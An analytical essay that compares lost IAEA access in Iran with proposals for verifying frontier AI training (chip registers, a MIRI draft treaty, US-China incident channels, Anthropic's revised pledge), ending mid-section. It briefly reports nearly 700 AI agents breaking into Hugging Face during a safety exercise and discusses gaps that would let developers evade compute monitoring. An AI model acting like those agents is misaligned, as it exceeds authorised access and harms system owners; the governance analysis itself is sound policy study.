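On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. Israel began bombing Iran the next morning, so the agency cancelled the visit. On 22 June the United States attacked three nuclear facilities. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

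Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July. Iran said it was worried about safety and complained that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

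Inspectors returned to Bushehr in late August. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran also agreed to send a written report on the bombed sites and the material in them. In October and November inspectors carried out ten inspections at sites that had not been attacked. They did not inspect any of the bombed sites, and Iran did not send the report.

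On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report regularly on Iran's uranium and on its compliance with Security Council resolutions that Iran considers void. Iran told him the same day that the Cairo agreement was "no longer valid". In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025), Iran's ambassador blamed the situation on the American and Israeli attacks.

Inspections at the undamaged sites continued for a time after the Cairo agreement ended. By late February 2026 the IAEA had visited each of them at least once since the attacks, except for a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. But on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped work. According to the IAEA's report of 4 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), satellite images later showed damage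 to the entrance buildings at Natanz, to a heavy water plant and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

### How resolution 2231 produced two opposite claims

In July 2015 the UN Security Council endorsed the nuclear deal in resolution 2231. The resolution ended six earlier ones that had imposed sanctions on Iran and ordered it to suspend enrichment. The present dispute comes from how two of the new resolution's provisions about the future interact.

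Resolution 2231 was due to terminate on 18 October 2025, ten years after the participants formally adopted the deal, and the Council would then close the Iranian file. The resolution also included "snapback", a way to bring back the six old resolutions. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance by another. The old resolutions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within thirty days to keep them lifted. A single permanent member could therefore get its way by vetoing a continuation, as with the Syrian investigators. If snapback took effect, the end date would no longer apply.

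Britain, France and Germany sent such a notification on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay snapback for up to six months if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the old resolutions lifted. In the European and American view, the resolutions came back into force on 28 September and the October end date therefore never took effect. A year later, the four Western governments told the IAEA's Board that the restored provisions were "a clear, legal and operational reality" (UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)).

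Iran, Russia and China argue that the notification was invalid, so the thirty days never started. They say the three European countries had themselves broken the deal by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits and by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023. They also say those countries had not properly used the deal's procedure for settling disputes. If they are right, resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025, and the old resolutions ended with it. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that any measure based on snapback was "null and void".

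The European reading fits the resolution's text better. The resolution required only that a participant believe there was significant non-performance, and by June 2025 Iran had more than forty times the enriched uranium that the deal allowed. The three European countries had also started the dispute procedure in January 2020.

There is a precedent for arguing that a state can lose the right to use snapback. When the United States tried to use it in August 2020, most of the Council, including Britain and France, refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the deal. An important difference is that Britain, France and Germany never left. Iran can say, however, that staying in a deal means little without carrying it out. No court has ruled on the question.

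Each government therefore acts on its own interpretation. The Western states hold that Iran is under a binding order to stop enriching uranium and that the IAEA must check whether it has stopped. Iran, Russia and China say that the agency "lacks a legal basis" even to report on the matter (Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*). Their argument does not affect inspectors' right to enter declared sites, which comes from the 1974 safeguards agreement. Iran accepts that this agreement is in force but says it cannot currently carry it out normally.

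### What the inspectors no longer know

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock, from 13 June 2025, was 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified nearly all (432.9 kilograms). By the agency's usual measure, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form is roughly enough for one bomb. The 60 per cent material contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. This agrees with Grossi's figure in Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council*. He added that having the material does not mean having a weapon.

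The agency tries to check uranium of this kind often enough to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within a month. By November 2026 it had not checked Iran's for about seventeen months. At least some of the uranium had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images, but could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. It has never visited the enrichment plant that Iran announced the day before the first attack, and does not know the plant's exact location.

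Inspectors could probably repair much of the damage to the uranium record if Iran cooperated fully. They have a reliable starting figure of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and if Iran showed them that amount, they could weigh and test it. They would also have to measure the less enriched uranium to check that Iran had not secretly made more of the 60 per cent material. But if Iran showed them only 300 kilograms and said that bombs had buried or scattered the rest, they would have to search the wreckage for the difference and might never learn whether all of it was there.

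Inspectors have no recent starting figure for Iran's centrifuges because they last had access to the workshops in February 2021. If Iran gave them a list of its machines, they would have little to check it against. Other governments would worry much less about an unknown number of centrifuges if inspectors could see all the uranium, and less about missing uranium if inspectors knew where all the centrifuges were.

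This does not show that Iran has moved its uranium or started building a weapon. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Satellites can support that statement for known sites above ground, but they cannot rule out work in an undiscovered workshop.

### The referral to the Security Council

Grossi told the IAEA's annual conference in September 2026 that inspectors had not carried out checks on the ground in Iran for more than six months, according to Infobae. The one exception was Bushehr, which inspectors visited from 1 to 3 June and again in September. Bushehr was never the main concern, because it is a power station that burns low-enriched Russian fuel.

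On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The IAEA's statute requires such a report after a finding of non-compliance, and the Western governments argued that the Board had already waited more than a year to give Iran time. Iran responded to the previous referral, in February 2006, by ending its first period of applying the Additional Protocol.

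The IAEA board's vote to refer Iran to the UN Security Council will probably change little there, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility" (Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

In a report on 13 November, the agency suggested "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Two days later, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's demands. On 19 November the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

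### A treaty that did not protect inspected sites

Many Iranian politicians now say the NPT has lost its value for Iran. Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for the Iranian parliament's national security committee, called membership "meaningless" in March 2026, because it had neither protected Iran from nuclear powers nor prevented repeated strikes on its facilities (Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*).

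Iranian officials can understandably see cooperation with the agency as dangerous. Iran had let inspectors into Natanz and Fordow for years before Israel and the United States, both nuclear-armed, bombed the two sites. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted inspection of all its nuclear sites. Grossi, the agency's director general, cited resolutions by IAEA members stating that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. He also said, days after the first attack, that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. Both rounds of attacks began the day after the agency or its Board had issued something critical of Iran, although Israel and the United States had surely planned them earlier.

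Iran is also partly right about who stopped the inspections. Its ambassador said in November that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Inspectors were still checking the 60 per cent uranium in June 2025, when the attacks interrupted them.

The NPT never promised to protect inspected sites from attack. It offers members peaceful nuclear technology and a way to show others that they are not building weapons. Iran had made its own assurances weaker by failing to explain the uranium traces and by no longer applying the Additional Protocol. The European Union said in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that there was no credible civilian reason to accumulate so much highly enriched uranium. Iran denies that it wants a weapon, but no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium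 enriched to 60 per cent.

The attacks are also a poor legal reason for suspending the safeguards agreement, because Iran made that agreement with the IAEA, which did not attack Iran. In February 2026 Iran argued instead that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while threats continued. Grossi answered that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the threats being removed.

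Inspectors can't work in a hall that may be bombed again. The Western governments say that the agency sees no technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away, but in early September Trump was publicly threatening to strike a mountain site near Natanz. Safety does not explain why Iran would not discuss the new plant's design in an office in Tehran, as the agency offered. The missing written report is harder to judge, because if it revealed where Iran's uranium was and then leaked, Iran's enemies would know where to strike. Iran could have raised that problem in talks on how to report, but the agency says Iran never accepted its offer to hold them.

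By September Iran was asking for more than safety. Grossi said Iran had told the agency it would not cooperate until there was a wider political agreement. Gharibabadi's conditions in November confirm that Iran is using access to bargain with the United States.

### What leaving the NPT would involve

Iranian lawmakers have been preparing to leave the NPT. In late March 2026, while the war kept parliament from meeting, Malek Shariati announced an urgent bill to quit the treaty, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 deal and develop nuclear technology with friendly states (Iran International, *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran*, 2026). After the Board's referral, Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani told parliament on 20 September that another bill was ready. He said that staying in the treaty brought "nothing but losses" (Al-Ahed News, *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking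 NPT Withdrawal*). The speaker of parliament still had to allow a debate.

To withdraw from the treaty, Iran would have to give the three months' notice that Article X requires and state the extraordinary events behind its decision, in addition to any vote in parliament. Iran would have a better case than most states that have used such clauses, because the bombing of inspected nuclear sites is extraordinary and clearly related to the treaty's subject. The same could not be said of the military exercise that North Korea cited in 1993.

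The safeguards agreement lasts as long as Iran is a party to the NPT, so it would remain in force during the notice period. Once the withdrawal took effect, Iran would no longer have to send the IAEA accounts of its nuclear material or admit inspectors to Bushehr, and the agency would lose its right under the agreement to demand access to the bombed sites. The Additional Protocol and Code 3.1 would end with the agreement they supplement. An older agreement on the American-supplied research reactor in Tehran might come back into effect, but it would cover only a small part of the programme. Iran would remain responsible for any violations it had committed while a party to the treaty.

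If Iran left the NPT, the dispute over snapback would matter much more to inspectors. If the six old resolutions are in force, the Security Council still requires Iran to stop enriching and to give the agency access, whether or not Iran is in the NPT. If they are not, inspectors would have almost no legal basis for entering the country.

Inspectors now see only Bushehr, so they would lose little information on the day Iran left the treaty. Iran already keeps most of its programme out of sight by remaining a member and refusing access. If it left, it could no longer argue that it is a treaty member exercising its rights. A withdrawal notice might also persuade its enemies that it had decided to build a bomb, and they would have the three-month notice period in which to attack. This may be why the withdrawal bills have not become law.

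Iran's leadership, not parliament, decides whether to withdraw from the treaty. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that members were ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently but that the leadership would have to decide first. The same day, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that the treaty applied to Iran as long as it was a member, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il.

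## Monitoring of frontier AI so far, 2023–2026

No treaty has created an inspectorate for frontier AI, and no international inspector has the right to enter a data centre, count its chips or ask what they are used to train. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and created no inspectors. The histories of Korea, New START and Iran therefore apply to AI only by analogy. So far there are detailed proposals for an inspectorate, some loose agreements from 2026, and two earlier commitments that the people who made them, or their successors, have dropped.

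### What inspectors would check

Developers train a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. These are usually counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The total is roughly the number of chips times the speed of each chip times how long they run. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A hundred thousand of them would need about a month to reach 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand would need about ten months. A government that knows where the chips are can therefore estimate roughly who could train a large model and how soon.

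*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an early study, examined whether states would accept inspection of such chips. Baker expected three main objections: inspectors might expose secrets, checking would cost too much, and nobody had done it before. Nuclear negotiators had overcome similar problems. Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were, so states should be able to tolerate disclosing the location of a data centre. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as states already spend on nuclear safeguards, or less. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, so there is reason to start with an incomplete system for AI that governments can extend quickly.

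Baker's optimism depended on engineers first developing affordable ways to check chips without revealing the software and data on them. It was also based on the record of the strongest nuclear verification systems, which had no known major failure to detect cheating. But few states had tried to cheat under those systems, and American intelligence detected Russia's 9M729 missile long after the right to inspect had expired. A record of detecting cheating is also little help in predicting what happens when a government shuts the inspectors out.

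The most detailed design is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. They want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, so they propose very intrusive checks.

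Monitoring would begin with a register of chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because very few companies can make them. The register would resemble New START's declarations, but chips are much easier to move than missile silos. The supply chain may also become less concentrated. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy and was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was many years behind. If it catches up, the register will depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

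Under the draft, nobody could keep a group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored data centre. Inspectors there would first establish whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They would begin with continuous physical access and rely more on tamper-resistant devices in the chips as engineers developed them. The nearest precedent is probably the IAEA's daily access to Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which worked well until Iran withdrew its permission.

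The draft bans the largest training runs and requires approval and monitoring for medium-sized ones, so inspectors would also need records of what each developer had trained. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, whose work Baker uses, has proposed a way to check them. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model in training, and the developer would keep a log of the data and settings. Inspectors would later choose part of the run, repeat it and see whether the result matched the fingerprint. As with New START's missile inspections, the developer would not know in advance which part inspectors would choose.

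Counting chips does not reveal better algorithms, which get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This seems the weakest part of the design. The United States objected to the biological weapons protocol on the grounds that cheats would not declare the laboratories they used. That objection applies even more to research that a few people can do with notes and a small computer.

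A gap in inspections could also do more lasting damage than in most of the older arms-control cases. Inspectors who returned to a data centre after three months could still count the chips, but any model trained there in the meantime would fit on a few hard drives, and the owner could have copied it anywhere.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate verification. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. This would address one common complaint, because members could update a limit before it became as outdated as the Korean ban on new weapons. But if the two powers fell out, the council might stop meeting, as New START's commission did in 2022.

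The draft's supporters believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They admit that the political will is missing, that inspections could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about the technology in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They look for lessons in past cooperation and ask how governments could turn broad aims into specific, checkable claims. They divide the possible methods into oversight, such as interviews; infrastructure, such as monitored data centres; and proofs, which would provide technical evidence about a computation without handing all of it over. They write that these methods "vary in maturity" and think practical arrangements still need research, testing and talks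 with officials and industry.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The draft treaty can start early because it puts inspectors beside the chips until better devices exist. Whether Washington or Beijing would accept those inspectors is a political question, and neither government has offered to.

### What governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Officials had held a first exchange a few days earlier. There was no formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) pointed out. The two governments also use different names for the subject. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House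 said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Chinese state media still write "artificial intelligence".

An incident in July shows why a channel is needed. Nearly 700 agents (AI programs that act on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought unauthorised access of this kind was a likely reason for a warning, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He added that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then to agree on when to tell each other.

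They have not published such a threshold. The White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say what information each side would share, the Greek technology site InfoCom noted. By November, Bessent said the two sides would also exchange testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods would be useful, but it is different from testing the other side's models.

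The two governments had promised another round in November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that they had settled on the 27th, and on the 24th a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as upcoming. It remains unconfirmed whether the round took place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because a satellite can detect a missile launch but not whether an officer approved it.

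A larger group of countries went further in a non-binding declaration, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September and about twenty other leaders endorsed. The declaration, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. That could be the beginning of a verification body, but the declaration sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Trump has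 since said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted governments to enforce existing European law and computer-crime laws against the companies now, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is probably right about the speed, but European fines would not help the United States learn what a Chinese state laboratory was training, or help China learn what an American laboratory was training.

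Britain and France were among nine governments that signed a later text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Google, Meta or xAI. Developers promised to disclose known risks, to build ways of shutting models down, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories committed in general terms to information sharing, incident reporting and early-warning systems. They were vaguer about the details, recognising the value of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

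Separately, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Outside auditors could find faults in a company's safety work, but they would do little to reassure China, which is not part of the accord.

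| Arrangement | What someone is to check | Who checks | What leaving involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Nothing; each side decides what to report | Nobody | Ceasing to attend or answer |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Nothing specified | Nobody | No written text to withdraw from |
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Models before release, if developers agree | Independent evaluators, not yet named | Withdrawing support; no notice |
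| Paris Declaration | Models and developers' safety practices | National authorities and independent evaluators | Withdrawing support; no notice |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | An external auditor and a board committee | Ceasing to comply; no legal penalty under the accord |

A government can easily drop a channel of this kind. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not need to argue that the hotline was obsolete. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The present talks face similar friction. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and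 commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### The American reporting rule

President Joe Biden created the first American reporting rule for frontier AI by executive order, so his successor could end it with a signature, without giving notice to anyone. When a state leaves a treaty, the other parties can object or stop complying themselves, but a domestic rule gives other states no such rights.

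Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Companies that used more computation than this to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their size and location, which was a small step towards a chip register. The order did not create inspectors to check the reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to collect them every quarter, but never finished it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

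Republicans had called the order dangerous in their 2024 platform and said it hindered innovation. Days after the revocation, the White House said the order's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and threatened American technological leadership. Opponents also had a reasonable legal argument. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies needed for national defence, to demand test results from companies that mostly sold commercial software, and Congress had never voted on the rule. Supporters answered that the rule applied only to a handful of rich companies, required information they largely had already, and did not stop anyone from training a model.

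Very little of the case against the order was that it had become obsolete. It was less than fifteen months old when it was revoked, and if anything it had come early. By outside estimates, the first model above its threshold was probably Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which appeared four weeks after the revocation. The appeal to American leadership was partly about China, but the rule had not bound China in 2023 either. The main change since then was a new government. California used the same threshold of 10^26 in a September 2025 law, so its legislators evidently did not consider it out of date.

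After the revocation, the federal government depended more on what companies chose to tell it. This dependence also makes the channel with China harder to run. Biden's rule mainly covered training and tests, but it had made one department responsible for receiving reports from frontier developers, and the government could have extended that responsibility to the serious incidents that Triolo had in mind.

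### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

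Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become more dangerous. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company had hoped that policies like its own would encourage governments to regulate, but American policy had moved away from regulation. Scher and colleagues want far stricter limits than Anthropic does, but they accept part of this reasoning. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

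Critics replied that a pledge to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, welcomed the new reports but worried that without fixed limits the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that would alarm people. The company also judges how large its own lead is, and has a commercial reason to judge that lead small.

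Unlike the case against Biden's order, this was largely a claim of obsolescence, on the grounds that rivals were not bound. It described the market accurately but was weaker as a claim that circumstances had changed, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that its policy bound nobody else. The October 2024 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. The lack of federal regulation is better evidence of change, because it was reasonable to expect more rules when Biden's order came out six weeks after the original policy.

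But Anthropic did not have to meet any legal test to change its policy, because the policy was not a contract with its competitors or a foreign government. Customers and staff could complain or leave, and an American regulator might act against a company that misled the public about its practices. None of them could hold Anthropic to the old promise once it had openly changed the policy.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other technology leaders called for slower AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Anthropic's objection to pausing alone would not apply if its competitors slowed down too, but each company would need a way to check that the others had done so.

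## How fast limits on AI training go out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation, so a developer that keeps to a fixed limit on training computation can still build a better model every year. Finke points out that a cap on computation would therefore not pause AI development by itself. A few years after signing, a government might well be right to call such a cap obsolete.

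### Why the draft treaty counts computation

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs from 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. It caps further training of models that existed before the treaty at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They limit computation to 10^24 FLOP instead, because a developer can estimate computation in advance. The limit is a quarter of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which leaves some margin for new methods that get more capability from the same computation.

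Developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability. In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the computation. Efficiency had therefore improved by about 1.7 times a year. It seems to have improved faster for language models, but researchers disagree about how much faster.

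### Estimates of 3, 6 and 16 to 60 times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest of the main estimates, a factor of about 3 a year. The paper measures how accurately models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, then estimates how much smaller a model and its training data could become each year without losing accuracy. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and leaves out the later training behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer.

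Even this well-known figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its range as 1.5 to 64 times a year. The study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

The estimate of 6 times a year is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used test scores instead of text prediction. Models soon outgrow most tests, so the researchers combined results from 38 tests and 179 models into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F:

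C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. Comparing large and small versions of Meta's Llama models, which share the same methods, gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, which means the computation needed to reach the same performance fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

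The result depends heavily on k, which they estimated from only twelve models in three families. The individual families imply yearly savings by factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The researchers also left out distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model and so need much less computation of their own.

The highest estimates are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty. For each of a series of scores on a published index of AI capability, Scher drew a line through the models that had successively reached that score with the least computation. On the median line, the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average using weights that Scher chose himself gave a factor of nearly 60. The lines ranged from about 2 to 30,000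 a year, so neither figure is very reliable. Scher's best guess was 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

This post measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can repeat an existing achievement with less computation. They can copy published methods, train on the earlier model's output and benefit from knowing that the goal is possible. Frontier progress is how much further the best developers could go with a fixed amount of computation. Catch-up progress matters more for a treaty limit, because the limit fails once anyone can reach a dangerous capability below it, whatever help they had. The most direct estimates of catch-up progress are also the noisiest.

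Critics of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* replied that developers may have tuned newer models to the tests. Reasoning models also do more of their computation while answering questions, which a total of training computation leaves out. But one critic who called the method unreliable expected the computation needed to match a strong 2025 model to fall about thirteenfold in a year. The draft treaty assumes 3 times a year, which is probably too low for catch-up progress. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests 10 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50.

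### When a model fits under the limit

Suppose efficiency grows g times a year. A capability that needs C FLOP today will need C divided by g^t after t years. It falls to a limit L after

t = ln(C / L) / ln g years.

For a model like DeepSeek-R1, C is 4 × 10^24, so the requirement falls to the limit of 10^24 in ln 4 / ln g years. Falling another hundredfold, to 10^22, takes a further ln 100 / ln g years.

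| Yearly efficiency gain | What the estimate measures | Time until the model fits under the ban | Further time until it needs no monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Text prediction, pre-training only | 15 months | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Test scores, without distilled models | 9 months | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | Catch-up, median | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | Catch-up, weighted average | 4 months | 1.1 years |

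Even at the slowest of these rates, counting from R1's release, the first crossing comes in about April 2026, so a developer could probably match R1 today without breaking the draft's ban. The concern is much stronger models, since the draft would let people go on using models of R1's level. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fall below the ban's limit after 4.2 years at the slowest rate and 2.6 years at 6 times a year.

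These longer projections assume the trend would continue under a treaty, but it might not. Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments in which the advantage of a modern model design over an older one grew from 6-fold to 26-fold as training runs got larger. If some efficiency gains appear only at larger scale, stopping the growth of training runs would also stop those gains.

Better data, by contrast, can improve a small model without any increase in scale. In one early case of distillation, a small language model kept 97 per cent of a larger one's performance with 3 per cent of the training computation. A treaty would not remove the large models that already exist, so developers could keep using them to train smaller ones unless the rules prevented it. Efficiency would probably grow more slowly under a treaty than in recent years, but it is unlikely to stop.

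### Restricting the research

The draft's research restrictions are meant to slow this growth. They would limit monitored training runs to techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found an unlisted technique, they would have evidence that someone had done forbidden research. But developers would not have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP, so this check would miss experiments that small.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Inspectors could interview that many people, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

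Data makes the ban harder to check. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that most of the recent efficiency gains may come from better training data. The methods the draft covers include selecting and generating data. But companies also clean and write text for many permitted purposes, and an inspector would struggle to tell that work from banned work.

Even an imperfectly enforced ban could be worth having. If it cut the yearly efficiency gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, a model like R1 would take 3.4 years to fit under the limit instead of 15 months. A sudden discovery is the greater danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A discovery of similar size made in secret would more than close the fourfold gap between R1 and the limit, and other governments might get no warning.

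### Lowering the thresholds

Governments could instead lower the thresholds as methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, they would have to cut both thresholds by two-thirds annually to keep covering the same capabilities. After 4.2 years, the ban would begin at 10^22 FLOP and monitoring at 10^20. A single H100 chip can do 10^20 operations in just over a day, so inspectors would have to watch universities, small firms and some hobbyists.

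Lowering the thresholds can therefore keep a treaty useful for a few years but not indefinitely. It also does nothing about models that developers trained legally under the old thresholds.

### Limiting capabilities instead

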